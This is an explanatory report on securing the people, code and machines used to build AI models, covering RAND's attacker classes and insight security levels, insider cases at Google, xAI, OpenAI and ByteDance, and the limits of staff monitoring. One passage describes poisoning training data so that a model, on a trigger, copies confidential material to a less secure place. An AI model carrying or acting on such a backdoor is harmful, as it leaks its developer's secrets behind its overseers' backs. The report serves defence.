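# Securing the people, source code and machines that build AI systems

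## What does an AI development environment contain, and who attacks it?

An AI development environment is the set of laptops, servers, programs and user accounts that a company uses to build its models. It contains the source code that trains a model, the data the model learns from, the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), and the passwords and keys that connect these systems to one another. Securing the environment means deciding who can read each of these things, who can change them and who can interrupt the work, and enforcing those decisions against anyone who tries to get around them. Most of the methods come from ordinary software security. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide to AI security from a nonprofit foundation, advises companies to add training data, test data, model parameters and technical documentation to the security management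 they already have.

### From a laptop to the data store

Suppose a researcher finds that a different mixture of training data makes a model learn faster, and edits forty lines of code to try the mixture at full scale. The edit begins on a laptop, which security staff call an endpoint, meaning a device a person works on rather than a server. The laptop holds a copy of the team's source code, the notebooks where the researcher first tried the idea, and the messages and drafts that discuss it. It usually also holds what security staff call secrets, which are passwords, keys and access tokens that let a person or program into other systems. The researcher can read and change all of this. So can the administrators who manage the machine and, in most cases, any program the researcher starts.

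Programs have this reach because an operating system sets a program's permissions largely according to which account started it. When the researcher opens a malicious attachment or installs a compromised code library, the attacker's program runs under the researcher's account, with its permissions. It can open the researcher's files, copy the saved tokens and send both elsewhere. Disk encryption does not stop it, because the researcher unlocked the disk at login. Servers that receive a valid token cannot easily distinguish a thief from the token's owner. Some operating systems isolate applications from one another, but the scripts and command-line tools that developers use all day generally run without that isolation. An attacker who controls the laptop can therefore do about as much as the researcher can, and can then look for ways to gain more access.

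The change goes from the laptop to a repository, a shared server that stores the code and its history. The repository also stores configurations, the files that set which data a training run uses, on how many processors and for how long. In this example, the valuable part of the change may well be a dozen numbers in a configuration file. Colleagues on the same project can usually read everything in the repository, and any of them can propose a change. Microsoft's *Secure the engineering environment* recommends that companies block direct changes to production branches, the versions that real systems run, and require review and approval of every proposal. An attacker who compromises one account then cannot rewrite production code with that account alone, but can still read it.

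Once a colleague approves the change, an automated system called a build pipeline tests the code, packages it with the outside software it needs and sends the result to the cluster. The pipeline holds copies of the code, as well as the secrets it needs to log in to the repository, the package stores and the cluster. Few people have accounts on it, but it runs whatever code developers submit, including tests, so anyone who can get code into the pipeline can give it commands. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, lists build pipelines among the particularly sensitive targets because they contain research code and might have broad access to the rest of the organisation.

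The training cluster is a large group of specialised processors, with a scheduling program that assigns jobs to them. A training job reads the code, configuration and data, and periodically saves the weights. OpenAI's June 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* described research environments that ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on Kubernetes, a widely used scheduling system. The company put unreleased weights first among the assets to protect, alongside algorithmic secrets, and acknowledged that researchers need enough access to work efficiently. Maginative's trade-press account of the post, *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, lists role-based permissions, separated networks and key-management services among the controls. OpenAI's job advertisement *Security Engineer Infrastructure Security* extends the security work down to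 bare hardware and firmware.

The right to start a job is the most important permission to monitor on a cluster. A researcher who cannot open the weights directly may still be able to run code that can, because the job runs under its own account.

The last component is the data store, which holds the training and test data. Training jobs only need to read this data, but the people and programs that collect, clean and label it also need to write to it. Permission to change what a model learns therefore often belongs to a different group than permission to train it. Much of the data is not very secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that companies often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. An attacker may do more harm by changing such data unnoticed than by copying it.

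### Theft, tampering and disruption

An attacker on this route can do three kinds of harm, each requiring a different permission. Theft requires only read access. Someone with the researcher's token can copy the new data mixture without changing anything in the company's systems, so the company may never find out. Tampering requires write access, which lets the attacker edit the configuration so that the job also reads a file of poisoned examples, or add a backdoor to the code. Disruption requires permission to delete, lock or exhaust something. The company notices immediately when an attacker encrypts the data store for ransom or erases the saved weights halfway through a run.

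Theft, tampering and disruption call for different defences. Restricting read access helps protect against theft, as does encryption if the attacker lacks the key. Code review and signed records of changes help protect against tampering. Backups help with disruption but not theft. Microsoft lists several things an attacker can do from a compromised development environment, including reading data, adding vulnerabilities and backdoors, and attacking other internal systems. Blocking one of these does not necessarily block the others.

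Both RAND studies deal with theft. The 2026 study covers loss of confidentiality, and includes integrity and availability only where they affect it. The 2024 report leaves out most poisoning of training data, as unlikely to be part of a theft of weights. A company that meets RAND's recommendations has therefore not shown that it can resist tampering. Theft and tampering can each enable the other, though. In one attack in the 2026 catalogue, the attacker poisons training data so that the finished model later copies confidential material to a less secure place when it encounters a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Security practitioners at leading AI companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that they worried about this attack.

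Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, sorts defences into people, processes and technology. Screening developers before granting them access concerns people, requiring a second person to approve each code change is a process, and virus scanning on engineers' machines is technology. A company needs all three because each leaves gaps. A scanner has nothing to detect when a trusted employee copies a file by hand, and screening staff does not help when an outsider holds an honest employee's token.

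### What can stay on a server and what cannot

Weights are easier to guard. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice and prevent. They are also files with a definite location, so RAND's 2024 report could list five environments where they need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at a customer's site. It could also require, from its second security level upwards, that weights stay on servers and off local devices such as laptops. That rule removes whole groups of attacks on endpoints.

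No such rule exists for the researcher's data mixture, which is an algorithmic insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define this as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. By the time the training job starts, the insight is on the laptop, in the repository, in the pipeline, on the cluster, in a chat channel and a slide deck, and in the heads of everyone who reviewed it. It is also small enough to leak in conversation. Workshop participants in the RAND study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A glance at a screen can also reveal an insight. The study cites experiments from 2016 at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired hackers captured sensitive information just by looking in 91 percent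 of attempts, and needed less than 15 minutes in about half.

Whether stolen weights or a stolen insight is worth more depends on the thief. Weights provide a working model at once. An insight makes it possible to build better models, perhaps for several generations, but only if the thief has the processors, data and engineers to use it, or can sell it to someone who does. The potential gain is large. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

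### Five classes of attacker

A company has to specify which attackers it is defending against before it can judge how much protection is enough. The 2024 report introduced a scale of attackers' operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, which the 2026 study adopted unchanged. Each class has a rough upper limit on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
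|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
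| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Besides money, the two highest classes of attacker can draw on state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

OC3 is the odd class because it combines insiders, who misuse access that the company gave them, with criminal groups that have ten professionals and a million dollars. A disgruntled researcher has neither the money nor the team. RAND groups them because a robust defence costs about the same against either, although the specific measures overlap only in part. Measures that limit what one insider can do also limit an outsider who has taken over an employee's laptop, since that outsider looks like the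 employee from the server's side.

RAND defines the scale so that each class includes the capacities of all those below it, but the grouping breaks that rule because an insider may have no hacking skill. The grouping also means that defences matched to OC2 don't cover insiders. RAND acknowledges this and calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

Each class of attacker has a matching set of defences. For insights, these are the insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. ISL3, for example, aims to stop attackers of class OC3. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and adds to the corresponding measures for weights. RAND describes what it would probably take to protect a given insight against a given attacker, but leaves the company to decide whether the insight warrants that protection. A company might reasonably hold its weights to level 4 and its insights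 to level 2. RAND makes weaker claims for the higher levels, describing an ISL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the strongest states.

The study compares the levels using a hypothetical company. One team has developed a training recipe that saves a lot of computation, and an attacker steals the login of a researcher on another team. At ISL1 any employee can read any internal repository, so the attacker gets the recipe. At ISL2 managers share sensitive work only with those who need it, so the attacker gets that researcher's own files and perhaps a summary of the recipe. By ISL4 each team's data has separate encryption keys, so even full control of one team's servers doesn't expose the other team's data. At ISL5 the attacker has to mount a separate physical or human operation against each team.

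Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard ISL1 and ISL2 as close to existing good practice, and the experts they consulted largely agreed on what they should include. ISL3 begins to slow research noticeably, and ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a company operates. The experts disagreed about these higher levels. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures were worth the cost, while those from intelligence work mostly thought them essential for defending against states.

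### How RAND rated the attacks

The 2026 study drew on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended and ten more contributed to by submitting worksheets. The team also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts and searched the literature for real cases. Participants answered yes or no to whether each class of attacker could feasibly carry out each method of attack, and the team aggregated the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). It then compared the perceived strength of attackers with the perceived strength of the defences at each level, and adjusted levels that were too weak or too strong.

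The result is a catalogue of 44 attack vectors, RAND's term for individual methods, in nine categories. These are running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing access controls, AI-specific attacks, human intelligence, access to data or networks by unusual routes, physical access, and supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its suppliers or the shared software it uses. Thirty-eight vectors come from the framework of the 2024 report. The six new ones mostly exploit the fact that people can talk about insights and see them on a screen. They include former employees, shoulder surfing, and elicitation, which means drawing out information in a seemingly innocent conversation.

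The experts judged several attack vectors feasible for every class of attacker, down to the amateur with $1,000. The study's examples are exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering (tricking staff into helping) and compromises of the software supply chain. These attacks need little skill and succeed mainly because of human and process failures on the defender's side. The experts judged tampering with the hardware supply chain much harder for OC1 and OC2, since it takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

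These ratings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents, so they don't measure how often any attack happens. A score built from yes-or-no answers presumably reflects how many experts agreed, not how easily the attack works. The sample was small, and only one participant listed supply-chain attacks as an area of expertise, although software supply chains are part of the headline finding. The 2024 report, which drew on 32 interviews, printed a table of scores for each of its 38 vectors and each class of attacker. The 2026 study has no such table, so readers can't tell which ratings were close calls.

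A feasible vector is also not necessarily enough to steal the weights, because a vector is one technique and a real operation usually chains several. The 2024 definition, which the later study adapted, counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if it did not deliver them. It also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only commonplace defences. An amateur who finds a working password in a public file has made real progress, but may still be far from reaching the training cluster.

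A count of known incidents would understate the strongest attackers, which is a good reason to ask experts anyway. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed in 2024 said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This reason applies less to the weakest attackers, whose methods appear in many public cases, and the ratings for those attackers have outside support. The 2024 experts also agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about the state-level classes.

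The 2026 participants consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as the highest-priority threat. It includes bribery, planted job candidates and employees who say too much at conferences. If an insight can be explained in a short conversation, an insider can pass it on without touching a computer or leaving a trace in any log.

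## What have insiders at AI companies done?

Most of what the public knows about insiders at AI companies comes from accusations by employers and prosecutors. The exception is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in which a jury reached a verdict.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software to make graphics processors more efficient at machine learning, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the machines Google uses to train its models. He took information about Google's own AI chips, its graphics-processor systems and the network cards that connect them.

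According to the indictment unsealed in March 2024, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. He uploaded more than 500 files this way in about a year, starting in May 2022, without needing to hack anything. A tool that looks for known company documents leaving the network is unlikely to recognize a newly made PDF, and prosecutors said the conversion helped him avoid immediate detection. While employed at Google, he also secretly worked for two companies in China, one of which he had founded.

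Google did not notice until December 2023, when it detected a later batch of uploads. Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Late that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of one of the companies at an investor conference in Beijing. It then cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on days when Ding was in China.

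Google therefore had the records it needed more than a year before anyone searched them. It had no alert that would have made someone look in 2022, and it did not routinely compare badge scans with employees' login locations.

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, each punishable by up to ten years in prison (Fortune, 2024). In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious offence that requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026. The 11-day trial concerned thousands of pages of confidential material, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google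 Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a Washington think tank's brief, describes the theft as done on behalf of the Chinese government. The offence does not require this, since a thief can intend to benefit a government without taking instructions from it. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026).

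### Xuechen Li at xAI

Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in early 2024 and helped develop and train its Grok models, which put him closer to training methods than Ding had been. In August 2025, xAI sued him in a California federal court, alleging that he had copied confidential material from his work laptop to a personal storage system on July 25. By then he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. He resigned three days after the alleged copying. xAI also accused him of renaming and compressing files before the transfer, and of deleting his browser history and system logs.

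According to the complaint, xAI discovered the transfer on August 11 while reviewing logs from its security software, 17 days after the alleged copying. Ding's first uploads went undiscovered for a year and a half. The logs helped xAI investigate, but the software had not stopped the transfer, and Li had left the company two weeks before anyone read them. Deleting logs on a laptop achieves little if the security software has already sent copies to a server.

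xAI said that Li admitted taking files in a handwritten statement, at a meeting where his lawyer was present. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from generative-AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor, and ordered him to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. Such an order preserves the position while a case proceeds, and is not a finding that Li stole trade secrets. xAI separately sued OpenAI, which it accused of poaching staff to get at its secrets. Judge Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. An employee may take files to impress a new employer, or simply out of habit, without the new employer asking for them.

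### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

File-transfer logs don't cover what people say in meetings. On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at OpenAI. No jury has heard the allegations, and the law presumes him innocent.

Alfozan had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that he worked on a product team. He had no authority to enter the conference room or attend meetings there, which often dealt with unpublished research, product plans and relations with governments. Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) reports, citing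 court documents, that only executives and their assistants could reserve the room.

Prosecutors say he chose the room with help from an AI agent that OpenAI provides to its staff. Between August 17 and September 16 he allegedly asked it about building addresses, room capacities and calendars, and about where executives and outside partners met. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which relays BBC and CNBC reporting and the official account, quotes a request to list a room's meetings for the day. Any employee trying to book a room might ask one of these questions, and they are more suspicious together than separately, so this kind of search is hard to catch as it happens.

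Between September 24 and 30, someone allegedly used an account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask a second AI system, a chatbot, about building a continuous recorder, encrypting its memory card, listening live and adding a speech trigger. The complaint does not charge her. OpenAI has called the device sophisticated and designed to evade detection. The hardware was an off-the-shelf circuit board the size of a thumb, with a microphone and a memory card slot, so any sophistication was presumably in the software. If the allegations are right, one engineer with a chatbot could build such a recorder in days.

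OpenAI staff found the device on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company believes it had been there for about two days. There was no camera in the room, but cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded Alfozan nearby on ten days in September, including for more than four hours on September 28. By October 5 the room had a camera, which recorded him looking behind the television that afternoon. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet, identification and a second board of the same make. They kept the board. Gioino reported that when Alfozan later wrote to the company about items missing from the bag, he listed a credit card, cash, headphones and sunglasses.

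Physical inspection and cameras exposed the intrusion. A more basic control was missing, since someone with no right to be in the room could apparently walk in and leave a device there. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have noticed the questions to its internal agent. Gioino asked the company whether the prompts had set off an alert before the discovery, but had received no answer by publication.

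It is also uncertain what the recorder captured, because OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from its memory card. In November, however, prosecutors said that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. Many involved "discussions of what may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). If those recordings do span September and the device was installed on September 28, another recorder or a phone must have made the earlier ones.

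Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to the storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). In October, OpenAI had said it had no indication "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The later allegations do not necessarily contradict this, because the files may have been of other kinds.

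Alfozan faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The charge does not require prosecutors to show that he stole a trade secret or worked for a foreign state, but they raised his Saudi connections when they argued that he might flee. They say that a member of the royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers reply that the family bought one-way tickets more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the recorder, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he had an interview for American citizenship the following month. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) gives both accounts. The defence's explanation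 addresses the travel but not the recorder. Another of his lawyers told the BBC that the allegations were wholly out of character.

Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on October 19 after finding a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay bail of any amount, an offer Tse compared to a blank check. On November 24, Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-term friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

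The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Tse was talking about the evidence for espionage, and the remark did not settle whether Alfozan planted the recorder. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, and prosecutors replied that their investigation was unfinished. On November 25 prosecutors asked for Alfozan to be returned to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing was set for December 3. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

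### The intern at ByteDance

The cases at Google, xAI and OpenAI all concern information leaving a company. The main public case of an insider tampering with AI training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with training jobs on a research project. The intern worked on the company's commercial technology team and so had a normal account in an environment where colleagues share code, models and processors.

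ByteDance later accused the intern of altering code without authorisation. Unconfirmed accounts in the Chinese press said he used the files in which researchers save partly trained models. Some of these file formats can contain code that runs when another researcher loads the file. Someone who can change a shared model file can therefore run commands inside a colleague's job, with that colleague's permissions but without access to their account, and make the job crash or the model train badly.

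ByteDance did not say in its announcement how it traced the interference. Sabotage can go unrecognized for some time because large training runs often fail from faulty hardware or ordinary bugs. If the press accounts are right, the company had no way to verify that a shared model file was the one its creator had saved. Restricting who could read the file would not have helped, because the colleagues had to load it.

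Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that the interference had not affected its commercial services or large language models. In November 2024 it sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. According to the company, he denied responsibility and blamed other interns. A month later, an image-generation paper with him as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which suggests that rank in a company is a poor guide to technical skill.

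### Remote developers under false identities

Ding, Li and Alfozan all worked under their own names, but North Korean operatives have used stolen or invented identities to get jobs at American companies, where they received the same access as any other new developer. An accomplice in the United States typically keeps the company's laptop at home, in what investigators call a laptop farm, and installs software that lets the operative control it from abroad. The connection then appears to the employer to come from an American address.

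Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, helped workers use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. According to one of the associated indictments, a scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies.

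Fraudulent hires usually want the wages, which gives them a reason to do the job competently and quietly. But the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied company code repositories to personal accounts, and that some had held stolen data for ransom after their employers discovered them.

At least one developer of AI products has hired such a worker. The Justice Department said in the June 2025 announcement that an overseas conspirator had used a company laptop in early 2024 to reach export-controlled technical files at an unnamed California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean operative for its internal AI team. He had passed four video interviews and a background check. Security software flagged malware on his new laptop, and staff isolated the machine about 25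 minutes after the first alert. KnowBe4 reported no loss of data.

Neither company is known for training leading models, and no company that is appears by name in these records. This is weak reassurance, because prosecutors generally don't name victims and employers have little incentive to disclose such cases. The KnowBe4 case also shows a limit of catching operatives through malware, because one who only wants a salary, or who copies code with ordinary work tools, doesn't need to install any.

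### The OpenAI safety researchers

It is sometimes disputed whether an accused insider did anything wrong. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over alleged mishandling of confidential information. The company cited a "breach of trust". The researchers deny wrongdoing, according to Bot Mutiny, and CNBC did not connect their dismissal to the Alfozan case.

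Safety researchers often need access to unreleased models and unflattering test results, and their work benefits from criticism by people outside the company, so disputes over confidentiality are likely even when everyone acts in good faith. A dismissal is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a court verdict, because the employer writes the confidentiality rules, judges the breach and has its own reputation at stake. The employer may still be right, since a researcher who sincerely believes that a disclosure serves the public can expose something that helps a competitor or an attacker.

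In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling future AI systems, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI disagreed with much of his account of the company and said the security concerns he had raised with its board had not led to his dismissal.

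A safety document sent to an outside reviewer and a training recipe sent to a rival can look similar in network logs. To tell them apart, someone has to read the document, find out who received it and decide whether the sender had permission.

### What the known cases leave out

These cases are a biased sample, because each became public only after someone noticed it and a company, a prosecutor or the accused decided to speak. Ding drew attention by appearing at a conference in Beijing, and anyone who looked behind the television at OpenAI could have found the recorder. Someone who memorised a training recipe and described it to a friend would have left no such trace. Companies can also dismiss people quietly to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit that would expose more of the secret.

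Cases with a foreign connection probably have a better chance of becoming public. When FBI Director Kash Patel announced Alfozan's arrest, he called protecting American AI technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. A researcher who takes the same files to another American company is more likely to face a civil suit, or nothing. The cases therefore show which routes insiders have used or allegedly used, but not how often insiders steal or what share of thefts companies catch.

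| Case | Motive | Route | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted) | Benefit to his own start-up and to China | Text copied into new PDFs, uploaded to a personal cloud account | Alert on later uploads, news of his conference appearance, then a search of old logs |
| Li, xAI (civil suit) | Alleged benefit to a rival employer | Files copied from a work laptop to personal storage | Review of security logs after he had resigned |
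| Alfozan, OpenAI (awaiting trial) | Not established | Alleged hidden recorder, uploads and photographs | Staff found the device; cameras |
| Intern, ByteDance (civil suit) | Not established | Alleged changes to code used in training | Not explained in the company's announcement |
| North Korean remote workers (several convictions) | Wages, sometimes extortion | Jobs obtained under false identities | Criminal investigations; malware alert at KnowBe4 |
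| Three safety researchers, OpenAI (disputed) | Disputed | Alleged mishandling of confidential information | Unclear |

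## How are developers vetted and watched, and how well does it work?

Ding, Li and the ByteDance intern all had accounts their employers had given them for ordinary work. Passwords and locks do little against someone with a valid account, so companies also vet the people they hire, limit what each person can access, watch for misuse and close accounts when people leave. Security staff call these measures together an insider-threat programme.

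### Before the first day

Screening before hiring involves two checks that can fail separately. An identity check establishes whether the applicant is the person named on the documents. A background check searches that person's records for convictions, false degrees and invented employers. If the applicant has stolen an identity, the background check examines the victim's record, which may well be clean. The North Korean operative at KnowBe4 passed a background check. Companies can make impersonation harder by inspecting documents and handing over laptops in person. Anthropic expects more such attempts and warns in its stock-market filing of applicants "seeking employment under false identities", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

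Neither check does much against a candidate who applies under a real name with real qualifications. An intelligence service can pick a promising engineer years in advance and help them become a strong applicant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this candidate placement and describe it as costly but highly effective. They say such operatives remain difficult to detect even with ISL4 measures.

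Many insiders also have nothing to hide when they apply. According to *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014), spies are more often hired in good faith and later reach circumstances in which spying looks reasonable than hide the intention from the start. By 1985 nearly a dozen new American espionage cases were coming to light each year, and many of those arrested held high-level security clearances, according to *Espionage*, an account of the research that followed. To get those clearances, they had passed checks far more intrusive than any private employer's.

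That research came from PERSEREC, a Defense Department centre for the study of personnel security. One of its later reports, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Herbig coded their personal attributes, jobs and clearance levels from published sources, and compared those who began spying before 1980, in the 1980s and from 1990 onwards. This comparison can show how spies have changed, but not how well screening works, because it includes only spies and not the applicants whom screeners turned away. To measure that, an employer would have to hire some people who had failed the check and see what they did.

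Some security officers would like to go further. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's article on the hiring of insider-threat specialists, mentions recommendations for checks on social ties and finances, and even lie-detector tests. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined such tests for the American government and warned that an employer might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal people to improve its chance of catching one threat. In the council's example, reported in the newspaper article *ARE POLYGRAPHS LYING?*, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of ten spies in a workforce of 10,000 also fails about 1,600 loyal employees, or 200 for every spy caught. Spies may also learn to beat the test. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private companies in the United States from using lie detectors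 to screen applicants.

### Access and training

Under role-based access, a company decides which permissions each job needs and gives the same set to everyone in that job. This limits what a dishonest employee, or a thief using an honest employee's account, can reach, but it doesn't detect either of them. Its usual weakness is that people keep their old permissions when they change teams, so someone has to check periodically that each person's access matches their current job. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls of this kind after Alfozan's arrest. Role-based access would not have stopped Ding, whose job entitled him to many of the files he took.

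Training helps honest people who might otherwise give something away. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says that people seeking secrets rarely begin by asking for them. They may first make contact at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. The warning signs he lists include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business and encouragement to keep secrets (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). An engineer who knows these signs may report a contact before revealing anything. Training won't stop someone who has already decided to steal, and it may also show them what the company looks for.

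### What monitoring can pick up

Companies monitor staff with several kinds of software. Data loss prevention looks for sensitive files leaving by email, upload or memory stick. Behaviour analytics, or UEBA, looks for activity that is unusual for an account. It builds a baseline for each account from some weeks of records, such as login times, repositories opened and volumes of data moved. Often it also builds one for colleagues in similar jobs. It then scores new activity by how far it differs from the baseline and sends an analyst any account whose score passes a threshold.

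Monitoring software will give a high score to a researcher who normally opens three repositories a day and suddenly copies thirty, but also to one who has just changed projects or is working all night before a deadline. Such bursts are common in AI research, which makes a baseline hard to set. Slow, steady theft can go unnoticed. Ding's 500 files in about a year averaged roughly ten a week, which could easily look like normal work. If someone steals steadily from the first month, the theft becomes part of the baseline.

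Software that detects data leaving the company will also miss most tampering. The intern at ByteDance, for example, allegedly changed files that never left the company. To catch tampering, a company has to monitor who changes shared code, model files and jobs, and compare those changes with each person's assigned work.

Logs don't record conversations, but a canary trap can sometimes trace a leak that happened in one. The company gives different people slightly different versions of a training recipe or document, a technique Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at ISL4. If one version turns up outside, the altered detail points to the person or group who had it. The trap works only after the leak, and only if the company sees what leaked. The company must also give false details to its own researchers, so it has to choose details that cannot spoil an experiment.

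### Why most alerts point to innocent people

Malicious insiders are rare, and this limits monitoring more than any fault in the software does. In an invented example, a company has 4,000 employees, four of them malicious, and its monitoring software flags 80 percent of the malicious employees and 2 percent of everyone else. These numbers are fairly favorable to the software.

The system flags 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 malicious employees and 0.02 × 3,996 = 79.9 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is therefore

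3.2 / (3.2 + 79.9) = 0.039, or about 4 percent.

The alert is still informative, because it raises the chance that the person flagged is disloyal almost fortyfold from one in a thousand. But 24 of every 25 people flagged have done nothing wrong. A company that suspended everyone on the list would suspend about 80 loyal employees to stop three disloyal ones, and would probably miss a fourth.

An alert is a reason to look further, and the first look should be quick and discreet. An analyst can check whether the employee has joined a new project, whether a ticket explains the download and whether the files were sensitive. If each alert takes two hours to check, the whole list takes about 170 hours, or a month's work for one person, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding three thieves. The company can also take small, easily reversible steps, such as holding a large transfer until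 a second person approves it. Interviews, searches of private messages and suspension should wait for evidence of another kind.

Suppose the company runs a second check on the 83 flagged people, with the same error rates as the first but unrelated mistakes. On average, it would flag 2.6 malicious employees and 1.6 innocent ones, so a person flagged twice is malicious about 62 percent of the time. That justifies a formal investigation, but hardly a dismissal. In practice, the errors are often related. A researcher working all night before a deadline may set off alerts for both odd hours and large downloads. Because both alerts have the same innocent cause, together they are only slightly stronger evidence of malice than one alone.

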